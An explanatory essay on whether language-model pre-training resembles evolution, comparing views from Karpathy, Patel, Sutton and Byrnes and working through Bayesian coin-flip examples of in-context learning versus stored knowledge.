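# Pre-training as a substitute for evolution: does next-token prediction pass on knowledge or the ability to learn?

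## What evolution and pre-training each hand on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained for a long time before anyone uses them. In the first and largest phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. Researchers often compare pre-training with evolution because both are slow, resource-intensive processes that do much of the work of shaping an animal or a model before it faces its first problem. How far the comparison holds is disputed, and the answer depends on whether each process passes on knowledge about the world, the ability to learn about it, or some of each.

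In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast, Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI in its early years, described pre-training as a crude stand-in for evolution. Patel objected that evolution doesn't really supply knowledge. "It gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge," he said, and pre-training looks different. A freshly pre-trained model can name the capital of Mongolia, for example, which no newborn can do. But Patel added that the comparison could still hold if pre-training builds something that learns better afterwards, since it too would then have produced an algorithm. Karpathy replied that pre-training does both, supplying knowledge and producing an algorithm for learning.

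### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In next-token prediction, the task used for pre-training, a program feeds the model a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Pre-training repeats this step across trillions of tokens. Later training adjusts the weights further, but they stay fixed in ordinary use.

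What does vary in ordinary use is the context, meaning all the text in front of the model at a given moment: the user's question, any documents that came with it, and the answer so far. Suppose the context is this one line:

dog => chien, bread => pain, cheese =>

Given two worked English-to-French pairs followed by "cheese =>", a capable model continues with "fromage". Given only "cheese =>", it might just as well produce a price or a wine. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improvement on a task from material in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged.

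The name overstates what this example shows, though. The pairs showed that the task was to translate English into French, but the word "fromage" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it can only have come from the weights. Whether the model has learned anything here, or has only worked out which of its existing skills to use, is Patel's question applied to a single line of text.

### Two loops

Evolution and pre-training are both slow processes that shape a system which then learns quickly. Natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and each animal then learns within its lifetime without changing its genome. Similarly, pre-training changes a model's weights over many passages of text, and the model then adapts within a single context without changing its weights. Machine-learning researchers call any such arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn.

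The inner process need not work like the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on how minds and networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, explains that the inner algorithm can have its own learning rate and way of updating, and biases that the outer one lacks. The paper also describes a case in which a problem was new to the inner loop but similar to many that the outer loop had already processed. This complicates any claim that a model has solved something "new".

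The outer loop doesn't have to produce a learner. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report, gives the example of an agent rewarded for finding its way through a maze. If the agent is trained on one maze, it learns the solution to that maze, but if it is trained on mazes from a broad class, it learns a general strategy for exploring mazes it has never been in. In this example, the range of training mazes determines whether the agent acquires knowledge or an algorithm for finding it.

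*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, already described pre-training as the outer loop of meta-learning and called the inner loop "in-context learning". GPT-3 received tasks in three forms: an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or many examples, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The examples were other questions with their answers, so the extra seven points can hardly have come from facts in the prompt. GPT-3 got most of its score without any examples, and the examples helped it use knowledge it already had.

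In the same paper, GPT-3 could also unscramble words and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing one definition. Brown and colleagues thought such tasks were the most likely to be learned on the spot, whereas translation must be learned in pre-training. They described a spectrum that runs from handling a task drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, to recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to learning a skill from scratch. They declined to say where GPT-3 fell on this spectrum, expected the answer to vary by task, and added that it isn't clear which skills humans learn from scratch either. They also found that the benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with model size, which they said was perhaps a sign that larger models are better meta-learners. But larger models might also show this pattern because they have more skills from pre-training to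 recognise.

So the term "in-context learning", at least in the paper that made it popular, left open whether models really learn from the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term more narrowly, for cases in which a model appears to be learning a new task from the prompt. Many arguments about whether models "really" learn in context are partly about which of these meanings to use.

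### What the training objective rewards

The terms "knowledge" and "learning algorithm" are disputed, but defining them by a model's predictions makes them measurable. A model's knowledge is what it predicts about a subject before the context provides any information about it. Its learning algorithm is the rule by which its predictions change as evidence arrives. People who care about understanding or insight will find these definitions inadequate because they mention neither, but two people can check them on the same model and get the same answer.

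The training objective rewards both knowledge and the ability to learn. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is one bit if the probability was a half, two bits if it was a quarter, and almost nothing if it was close to one. Pre-training lowers the sum of these losses over whole passages. At the start of a passage, where there is no context, only knowledge can lower the loss. Further in, a model can also lower it by using information from earlier in the passage.

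It is possible to say exactly what the best predictor does. Suppose the training text comes from a mixture of sources, where a source is anything that produces text with regularities of its own: an author, a language, a genre, a coin. For each training sequence chance picks a source *s*, with probability P(s), and that source produces all the tokens. The model gets the tokens and never the name of the source. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then

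P(next token | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(next token | s, context)

where P(s | context) is proportional to P(s) × P(context | s).

The formula averages the predictions that each source would make, giving more weight to sources that are more likely to have produced the context so far. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. The prior, P(s), is the probability a learner assigns to each source before it sees the data.

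Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* why no other predictor does as well as the mixture. On average, any other predictor incurs an extra loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture's probabilities and its own, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities disagree and is zero only when they are identical. More intuitively, to minimise loss after a given context, a model has to match how often each token followed that context in training, and the formula gives those frequencies.

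Nobody programs this averaging into the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as amortised inference. Pre-training does the computationally heavy part of inference once, and the model reuses the result on every later context without applying Bayes' rule to an explicit prior. According to the same text, such a learner inherits the assumptions of its pre-training mixture.

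The result holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training reaches it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) rightly treats both conditions as open questions for experiment, since the mathematics identifies the predictor with the lowest loss but doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds it.

### Three models and a coin

Three hypothetical models, each pre-trained only on long runs of coin flips, illustrate the formula. All the flips in a run come from one coin, and each run uses a new coin. A coin's bias is its probability of landing heads.

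The fixed-coin model trains on coins that all have bias 0.7. The two-coin model trains on coins that have bias 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. The any-coin model trains on coins whose biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Afterwards each one receives flips of a new coin and predicts the chance that the next flip is heads. If pre-training has gone perfectly, the formula gives these predictions:

| Model | No flips yet | After 1 head | After 3 heads in a row | After 60 heads in 100 flips |
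| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-coin | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two-coin | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Any-coin | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.598 |

The fixed-coin model has knowledge of the coin's bias but no ability to learn from new flips. No run of flips in its training gave further information about the coin, so its predictions stay the same whatever flips it is given.

The two-coin model does respond to evidence. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four, so an excess of twenty heads over tails favours the 0.8 coin by 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The model therefore predicts a 0.80 chance of heads for a coin that has landed heads 60% of the time. This is task recognition, which means using the context only to identify which already known task applies. More flips at the same rate of heads would not correct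 the prediction, because they would only raise the odds of the 0.8 coin further.

The any-coin model estimates the chance of heads with Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of heads and divides by the number of flips plus two. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is 61/102, or about 0.598. This works even if no coin in training had a bias of 0.6. It is an example of task learning, in which a model uses the context to acquire a mapping that training did not contain, and the learning algorithm here is a single short formula.

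Before any flips, the two-coin and any-coin models both give heads a probability of one half. By the definition above, they have the same knowledge about the next flip and differ only in how they learn. But that difference comes entirely from their priors, which one could fairly describe as knowledge about coins in general. The distinction between knowledge and learning algorithm is real, since each can be measured, but an ideal predictor has no separate learning module because its expectations about the world determine how it updates.

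The middle columns show that after one head, or three in a row, the predictions of the recogniser and the learner differ by less than 0.02. After ten heads in a row, they are 0.80 and 0.92 respectively. An experimenter who shows a model three examples and sees it improve therefore learns very little about whether the improvement came from recognition or learning.

In terms of its formula, the any-coin model is also just recognising coins from a list, but its sum runs over a continuum of coins instead of two. Genewein and colleagues similarly don't count a bias that happened never to occur in training as a substantially new task for such a model. The model can learn the bias of any coin, but it fails on sequences that don't behave like coin flips. After a hundred flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, it still predicts 51/102, exactly one half, because its rule uses only counts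 and so can't learn the pattern. Learning "from scratch" always happens within some family of possibilities, so it is useful to ask how wide a model's family is.

### Whether real networks behave this way

Small networks trained only to predict coin flips can learn something very like Laplace's rule. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on short runs of flips from coins of unknown bias, then plotted the states its memory passed through. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the one theory predicts for a machine that keeps a tally of heads and tails. In the theoretical lattice, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point, because only the counts matter.

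Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran the test on two-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind current language models. They trained one on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, like the two-coin model, and another on coins with uniformly spread biases, like the any-coin model. Both networks tracked their ideal predictors at every bias and length tested. On new coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the two-coin network used 2.293 fewer bits over 256 flips than the any-coin network, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the ideal predictors.

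The narrower prior gains only that much when it is right, and it loses more when it is wrong. If a coin's true bias is 0.6, predicting 0.80 gives an average loss of about 1.12 bits per flip, compared with 0.97 for the best possible prediction and exactly 1 for always predicting 0.5. The two-coin model would therefore do better if it didn't respond to the evidence at all. Its excess loss of 0.15 bits recurs on every flip, while the any-coin model's excess shrinks towards zero.

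The 0.80 calls for some caution, because the two-coin model would almost never have seen 60 heads in 100 flips during training. That is five standard deviations below what a 0.8 coin is expected to give, and a real network might respond to such a run quite differently. Feder and Urbanke have relevant evidence from transformers trained on a more elaborate source, sequences of 64 symbols in which each symbol stood for a pair of items that changed independently. For the test, they broke this independence by scrambling which symbol stood for which pair. An ideal predictor that keeps its training assumptions can never fully recover from this. After 1,024 tokens at one setting, its loss was still 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that had the true parameters. The transformer's loss was 2.309 bits higher, which suggests that it had learned the wrong assumptions along with the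 useful ones.

The training data determine what the best learner would be, but a network that is too small or stops training too soon ends up as a cruder one. In another of their experiments, the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so a model had to work out the assignment each time. Two-layer transformers fell 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token short of a predictor with the true parameters, about as far as a method that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as many training sequences fell short by 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the ideal learner.

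### What the training data decide

The three coin models share one objective and could share one architecture, but they differ in what their training sequences had in common. Feder and Urbanke make the general point that if every sequence comes from a source with fresh parameters, training cannot reveal the parameters of the next sequence, only the family of sources and how the parameters are distributed. The model stores whatever stays constant across the training data in its weights as fixed knowledge, and has to learn the rest from context. Something similar presumably holds for evolution, where learning during a lifetime adds nothing about a feature of the world that never changes between generations.

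If so, examining next-token prediction alone can't settle Patel's contrast, because the objective is compatible with a model that only stores, one that only recognises and one that learns. Experimenters have since measured how varied the training tasks must be before training produces a model that learns. The match between training tasks and later ones also matters. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived how a simplified model's error depends on that match.

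Context cannot always make up for what the training data left out. Genewein and colleagues pre-trained small networks on coins whose biases were spread uniformly, then searched for the best prompt to turn them into specialists, even allowing arbitrary numbers that correspond to no coin flip. They found a prompt that made the network's predictions optimal for a single coin of bias 0.2, but none that did so for an even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, although both biases were within the training range. Evidence tends to narrow a learner's expectations towards one possibility, and this task required keeping two open. The networks could be specialised for the mixture by changing their weights, in another round of the outer loop.

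Nobody can write down the mixture for web text. Genewein and colleagues describe the largest models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown and very rich collection of sources, and give limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why the ideal may not describe them. Still, all three coins have counterparts in ordinary writing. The French word for cheese is the same in every document, so a model can store it. The language varies between documents, but over a known list, so a model can recognise it from a few words. Writers also invent details for a single document, such as the name of a character, the notation of a proof or the house rules of a card game. Training on other documents cannot supply these, so a model can predict them only by learning them from the document itself.

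## The view that pre-training does evolution's job

Two weeks before the interview, Karpathy had set out his comparison in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and an earlier guest of Patel's. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Sutton wants AI systems to learn this way from the start, as he thinks animals do, without a long stage of imitating web pages. Karpathy replied that animals, like pre-trained models, don't start from scratch.

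His example is a newborn zebra, which can run across the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn to run that quickly by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, as an untrained reinforcement learner would. Karpathy concludes that evolution must have left a "powerful initialization" in the zebra's DNA. An initialization is the set of weights a network has before training begins. He thinks much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and that the rest is fine-tuning, meaning further training of a network that is already capable.

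An artificial network also has billions of weights to set, and Karpathy argues that this takes a training signal with a lot of information in it. No one will rerun evolution to get that signal, but the internet has a large amount of text. He sums this up as "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He presents it as one candidate solution to the cold-start problem, the difficulty of learning by trial and error when you can't yet do anything.

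A newborn zebra's ability to run is good evidence against the blank slate, but the zebra is a convenient example, since a human baby takes about a year to walk. Running on four legs over firm ground is also a problem that stays the same from one generation to the next, so evolution could store a solution. The example doesn't show how much of what a person uses to learn algebra comes from evolution.

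### Why trial and error needs a starting point

Karpathy ran into the cold-start problem himself at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. He told Patel that the project came far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random earns a reward so rarely that it will "burn a forest" of computing and still learn nothing.

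For example, suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with twenty options at each step. An agent that picks at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. The usual training methods scale each adjustment by the reward, or by how far the reward differs from the average, so the agent learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all score zero. An agent that already picks the right action 80% of the time succeeds in about one attempt out of nine, so training has successes to reinforce.

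Next-token prediction has no such problem, because every token in a passage gives the network something to correct, however bad its guesses are. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and almost none when failure is nearly certain. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", and he considers reinforcement learning wasteful even after pre-training. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three more likely, including any mistaken steps.

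DeepMind's AlphaZero did master Go from random weights, without studying human games. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed environment and that it's hard to see what the equivalent would be in the messy real world. Go also makes it easier to start learning from random weights, because one side wins every game when a program plays itself, so even random play gives it a signal to learn from.

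Developers now build agents that use computers on top of language models, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code puzzles, has spread. Both developments fit his account. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's December 2025 description of this reinforcement learning stage, in which models spontaneously learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches. This is a success for pre-training as a starting point, but some of a finished model's problem-solving may come from reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to tell how much pre-training contributed.

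### Knowledge as a hindrance

Karpathy told Patel that the starting point has two "unrelated" parts, the facts and the ability to learn. He thinks the ability to learn consists of small circuits that form as the network picks up what he calls the algorithmic patterns in internet text. A multiplication table would be one such pattern.

He values the circuits much more than the facts. He calls what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection" and compares text in the context to working memory. A model's answer to a question about a book is often roughly right, but it gets much better when the chapter is in the context. He suspects that the facts also do harm, because models rely on them and then do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

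His evidence came from writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. Training ran on eight processors, which have to combine their weight adjustments at each step. Most programmers leave this to a standard component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Karpathy had written his own routine, but the coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component. They also added defensive error-handling that he didn't want and used outdated functions. He found them more useful for boilerplate and for rewriting a component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, where he could check the result against a working version and tests.

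Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, also reports that models keep trying to make the same change to match their priors. He doesn't blame the prior, since hardly anyone writes their own version of that component, but it bothers him that telling the model that the user has done so doesn't overcome the prior.

This seems the better diagnosis. Suppose a model's prior is that 999 programs in 1,000 use the standard component. If the code in the context is a million times more probable in a program with a custom routine, an ideal predictor ends up favouring the custom routine by about a thousand to one. Strong prior knowledge doesn't stop such a predictor from learning. The models in the anecdote gave the context too little weight, and it's unclear whether removing their knowledge of PyTorch would have fixed that.

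The anecdote is also dated. Willison replied at the time that coding agents that were really good at running tools already existed, and Karpathy soon came closer to this view. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes him as saying on 26 December 2025 that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and could be ten times more powerful with the new tools. By June 2026, in a comment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that Willison reproduces, he said working software increasingly comes "on a tap". Neither remark is about the fault he had complained of, and a model might improve at coding through greater knowledge as easily as through more careful use of the context.

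### The cognitive core

As a remedy, Karpathy proposes removing some of the knowledge and keeping what he calls the cognitive core, a model that has the procedures for thinking and solving problems but looks up most facts when it needs them. It would also be able to identify gaps in its knowledge. He guesses that a billion weights could be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of the time.

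Karpathy argues that this would help by comparing models with people. People can't recite a string of random numbers after reading it once, whereas a language model can memorise one after a pass or two of training. He sees the human weakness as an advantage, because a learner that can't memorise has to look for general patterns. He thinks today's models are so large mainly because their training text is so bad. A random document from a pre-training collection is often junk, such as strings of stock symbols, and a big model uses most of its capacity for what he calls "memory work". He proposes using capable models to reduce the training text to its cognitive components, then training a small model, probably by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one.

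Better text does improve training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public text collections and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest computing budget, they attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model design. But they scored the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can get right by knowing more facts. The result therefore supports his enthusiasm for better data more than his plan to remove the knowledge.

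Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unneeded information uses extra computing power, but not that knowledge gets in the way of thinking. He says a version of himself with the same abstract intelligence and far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", and offers young people as an example. He would like to remember more than he does, and points out that star athletes can often recount every play of a game. He is even unsure about the junk text, inferring that it must be doing something useful because developers could easily filter it out.

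Some of his readers defended Karpathy in the comments, and one had a better argument than Karpathy's. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces the right answer. If the model has memorised the answer, recalling it is easiest, so the model is rewarded without having to reason. On this account, knowledge can spoil the training of an actual thinker even though it wouldn't harm an ideal one. Reinforcement learning should then improve reasoning more on problems whose answers the model hasn't seen, which can be tested. Another reader thought ten million weights might be enough for the core. Someone else objected that human infants have over 100 trillion synapses, though that count includes the synapses used for seeing and moving as well as thinking.

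Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. When Patel asked why the core shouldn't be far smaller than a billion weights, Karpathy said that a model needs some basic knowledge, because if you have to look everything up, you "can't think in your head". Mowshowitz wants a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base" for many tasks. They still differ on how much knowledge thinking requires, and on whether any knowledge beyond that does harm or only takes up space.

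That is also where "unrelated" looks too strong. Removing the prior from the any-coin model would also remove its ability to learn, whereas a language model could presumably lose the capital of Mongolia and reason as well as before. Much of what a language model learns falls between these two cases, such as how to tell deliberate oddities in a program from bugs. Experiments would have to show whether facts can be separated from skills in a real network.

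### If the facts are incidental

Patel suggests that pre-training might pass on the ability to learn. This leads to a stronger comparison with evolution, in which the facts a model learns are only a by-product of the training task.

Patel is impressed that a model can go back and correct its own mistakes within a single conversation. He argued that gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in pre-training, produced this ability, but that learning within the conversation works by a different process, just as people don't learn by natural selection. Karpathy wasn't sure that the two processes differ. He said that networks trained on simple line-fitting problems show signs of something like gradient descent inside their layers, so learning within a conversation may work in a similar way to pre-training. Patel's claim that pre-training produced the ability doesn't depend on whether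 the processes differ.

This reading implies a prediction that Karpathy's looser version can avoid. If pre-training matters because of the learner it produces, then training a network on sequences that contain no facts about the world should still give it a head start on language. If it gets no head start, the facts contributed more than this reading allows.

Patel also offers a more modest defence of pre-training. According to a summary of *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), an episode he released three days after Karpathy's post, he treats pre-training on human text as a prior for later reinforcement learning. He compares it to the fossil fuels a civilisation burns on its way to renewable energy. On this view, pre-training is useful whether it supplies facts, the ability to learn or both.

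### Same role, same mechanism, same product

"Pre-training is like evolution" can mean three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. It can mean that pre-training fills the same role, by giving a network a starting point that makes faster learning possible. It can mean that the two work by the same mechanism. Or it can mean that both produce minds with a similar balance of knowledge and ability to learn.

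Karpathy claims that pre-training and evolution play the same role but work by different mechanisms. Evolution selected genomes by survival, and each genome then had to grow a brain. Pre-training sets the weights directly, by imitating human documents. When Patel objected that DNA has no room for the strength of every connection in a brain, Karpathy agreed, and added that the genome must encode some learning algorithms that take over after birth. He could agree without giving up his claim about role, because the objection is about mechanism. It would threaten that claim only if it showed that a newborn has no useful starting point, and the zebra plainly has one.

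Karpathy is less settled on what pre-training produces. In his post, he describes language models as "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents, and a fundamentally different kind of intelligence from animals. But he also thinks that further training might make them more animal-like, or that they might stay permanently different and still be enormously useful, as planes are despite being unlike birds. In the interview, he went further and expected artificial systems and brains to converge on a similar cognitive architecture.

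He has kept the distinction since. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a December 2025 essay, he repeated that the industry is summoning ghosts, and listed the architecture, the training data, the training algorithms and especially the optimisation pressure as differences from animals. On 20 April 2026 he spoke at *AI Ascent 2026*, a conference run by the investor Sequoia. According to a third party's notes, also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, he restated the contrast there and admitted that it might be "a little bit of philosophizing". A month later he joined Anthropic's pre-training team. According to Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*, his job there is to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research.

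## The view that evolution gave a learning algorithm and pre-training does not

One can accept that animals start life with an advantage and still reject Karpathy's comparison, on the grounds that evolution gave animals a way of learning, whereas pre-training gives a model the results of learning. Richard Sutton, Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope have each defended something like this view, but they draw quite different conclusions from it.

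### Sutton's objection

In *Richard Sutton*, the September 2025 interview that prompted Karpathy's post, Patel suggested to Sutton that imitating human text gives a model a good prior, which later training can build on with experience. Sutton disagreed: "To be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing." To him, prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, which only makes sense if something can show the guess to be wrong. A squirrel that expects a branch to hold finds out when it lands, but a language model gets no comparable signal when it says something to a user, because its training never defined the right thing to say, only what a person would have said.

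Sutton also thinks intelligence requires a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can use reward to distinguish better actions from worse ones. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a language model's goal. Sutton doesn't count it as one, because predicting a token doesn't change which token arrives.

Sutton also denies that language models make predictions in the sense that matters. In his view, they predict what a person would say, while an animal's model of the world predicts what will happen if the animal acts. When Patel pointed out that you can ask a model how a user is likely to reply, Sutton said that the model won't be surprised by a different reply and won't change because of it.

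That is true of the weights in ordinary use, but too strong as a general claim. Pre-training text contains both sides of many conversations, so a model learns to predict replies, and each prediction error adjusts its weights. In ordinary use, an unexpected reply becomes part of the context and changes later predictions, just as each flip changes the any-coin model's estimate, but this change does not outlast the conversation.

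Sutton wants lasting change because he thinks the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training phase can cover it, a view he calls the big world hypothesis. A new employee becomes useful by getting to know particular clients and how one company works, and nobody could have taught them all of that in advance. A long enough context could hold some of this knowledge, but Sutton thinks it belongs in the weights.

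### What animals learn from

Sutton also appeals to how animals learn. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and he says psychologists recognise basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error but none for imitation. Even speech doesn't work by direct copying. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a very different sound would come out. He had to discover for himself which movements work.

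Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but considers such copying a small addition to the learning people share with squirrels. How small it looks depends on the kind of learning you want to explain, since a squirrel is a good model of how a person learns to get around but not of how a person learns algebra.

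Sutton agrees with Karpathy that a reward carries very little information, but says that an animal also learns from everything it senses. His ideal agent has a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions. The transition model can learn from every observation, whether or not a reward follows. This would help with the cold-start problem, since an agent that clicks at random on a web page learns what the buttons do, but it could still take a very long time to complete a ten-step task by chance.

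### Patel's replies

Patel answered Sutton in a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He uses the fossil-fuel comparison, borrowed from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to answer the charge that imitation is a dead end. Nobody, he argues, could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo, which learned from human games before playing itself, was already better than any human at Go. AlphaZero was better still without human games, but Patel infers from this that human data stops helping much at a large enough scale, not that it does harm.

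Sutton had partly conceded this in the interview. He said that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and then adding methods that scale, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. This is the theme of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods built around human knowledge. He suspects that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in. He may be right about researchers, but that doesn't show whether a pre-trained network has acquired an ability to learn.

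Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning aren't different in kind. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model makes a guess and gets a reward that depends on how good the guess was. It is possible to make this precise. Suppose a model gives probability p to the token that really comes next, picks a token at random according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, so reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise p, while pre-training adjusts them to raise log p. For any single token, the two adjustments are related by

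∇ log p = (1/p) × ∇p

where ∇ is the gradient, the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The direction is the same, but pre-training multiplies the size by 1/p. If the model gave the right token one chance in a thousand, pre-training pushes a thousand times harder.

This fits Patel's idea of using imitation first, but it doesn't address Sutton's complaint that a model's guesses in pre-training have no effect on what comes next.

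In his best reply, Patel accepts the complaint that predicting human text isn't feedback from the world, but asks whether it helps a model learn from such feedback later. Reinforcement learning has produced models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications, and he thinks it could not have done so starting from random weights. He compares objecting to imitation as a first step to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because they plan to serve it cold.

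This seems right. A prior in reinforcement learning only has to get training past the cold start, and it doesn't have to be a belief about anything. Sutton's answer to the Olympiad example was that maths is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. That limits how widely Patel's evidence applies, but in maths, imitating people still gave a system a usable start.

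Patel also concedes that language models don't keep learning once in use, need far too much data, and depend on a limited supply of human text. He thinks developers work in the opposite order from evolution, which produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate. Developers build an imitator first, then use rewards to turn it into an agent.

### Learning that never stops

Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that learn continually. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton had argued a month earlier that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. This criticism applies more to a model that has only been pre-trained than to one also trained on problems with checkable answers.

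Sutton's position in the Sequoia Capital interview is closer to Karpathy's than one might expect. He says that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other, although their supporters have usually been opposed. He expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning from scratch. He therefore accepts inherited knowledge, as long as it comes from an agent's own experience and learning continues afterwards. Javed likewise has no objection to any amount of pre-training, provided the model keeps learning.

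The two don't think adapting within a context is enough. Javed describes it as a change in the model's state. The model has already learned in pre-training how to respond to different contexts, and new text only selects the response. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then learn over two or three years to do it by watching their feet. Their brains changed because something that had been true of their bodies for decades no longer was.

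Simply updating a network on each new example doesn't work, because the update tends to damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far one update can move it, and to have the system learn the step sizes too. Most weights would then barely move, and a new example would change only the ones that need to change. He also wants to keep adding units with random weights, so that the network can build new concepts from them.

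Javed says that developers couldn't add these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one, which would learn about the world and how to learn at the same time. If this worked, pre-training would pass on both knowledge and a learning algorithm, so the objection is to how developers do pre-training today, not to a long first phase. But no one has built the full system. Sutton admitted in a talk on 19 July 2026 that his design can't yet be implemented and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to a Chinese news report (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

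### The genome as source code

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in the brain, proposed a different mapping in 2021. His example was an agent that learns to play Pac-Man, but the mapping extends naturally to language models.

| In biology | Karpathy's comparison | Byrnes's mapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Pre-training | Engineers who write and revise the code |
| What a newborn starts with | Pre-trained weights | The code of a learning algorithm, with weights still to learn |
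| Learning during a lifetime | Later training and learning in context | Training, including pre-training |
| An adult's knowledge and habits | The finished model | The trained weights |

In this mapping, evolution's counterpart is the engineer who chose the network's design and the rule for updating it. Byrnes grants that animals are born with instincts, some very impressive, so the running zebra does not contradict his view. But he thinks they are born without knowledge, in the sense of a web of connected concepts, partly because a genome is tiny compared with the brain it helps to build.

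Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that pre-training would produce a good learner. Suppose you want a system that can read a biology textbook and then pass a quiz. You can reward knowledge by giving the quiz without the textbook. Rewarding the ability to learn is harder, because whatever you ask the system to learn, it will do better if it already knows more biology. Training can therefore improve the score by adding knowledge without changing the learning procedure. Byrnes suggests that evolution didn't have this problem because the genome is too small to store the answers.

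The difficulty exists, but only for facts that recur across documents. Pre-training rewards the ability to pick up details that a writer invents for a single document. It may not reward the slower learning that a textbook demands, since few passages require a reader to master a whole new subject before the next sentence makes sense.

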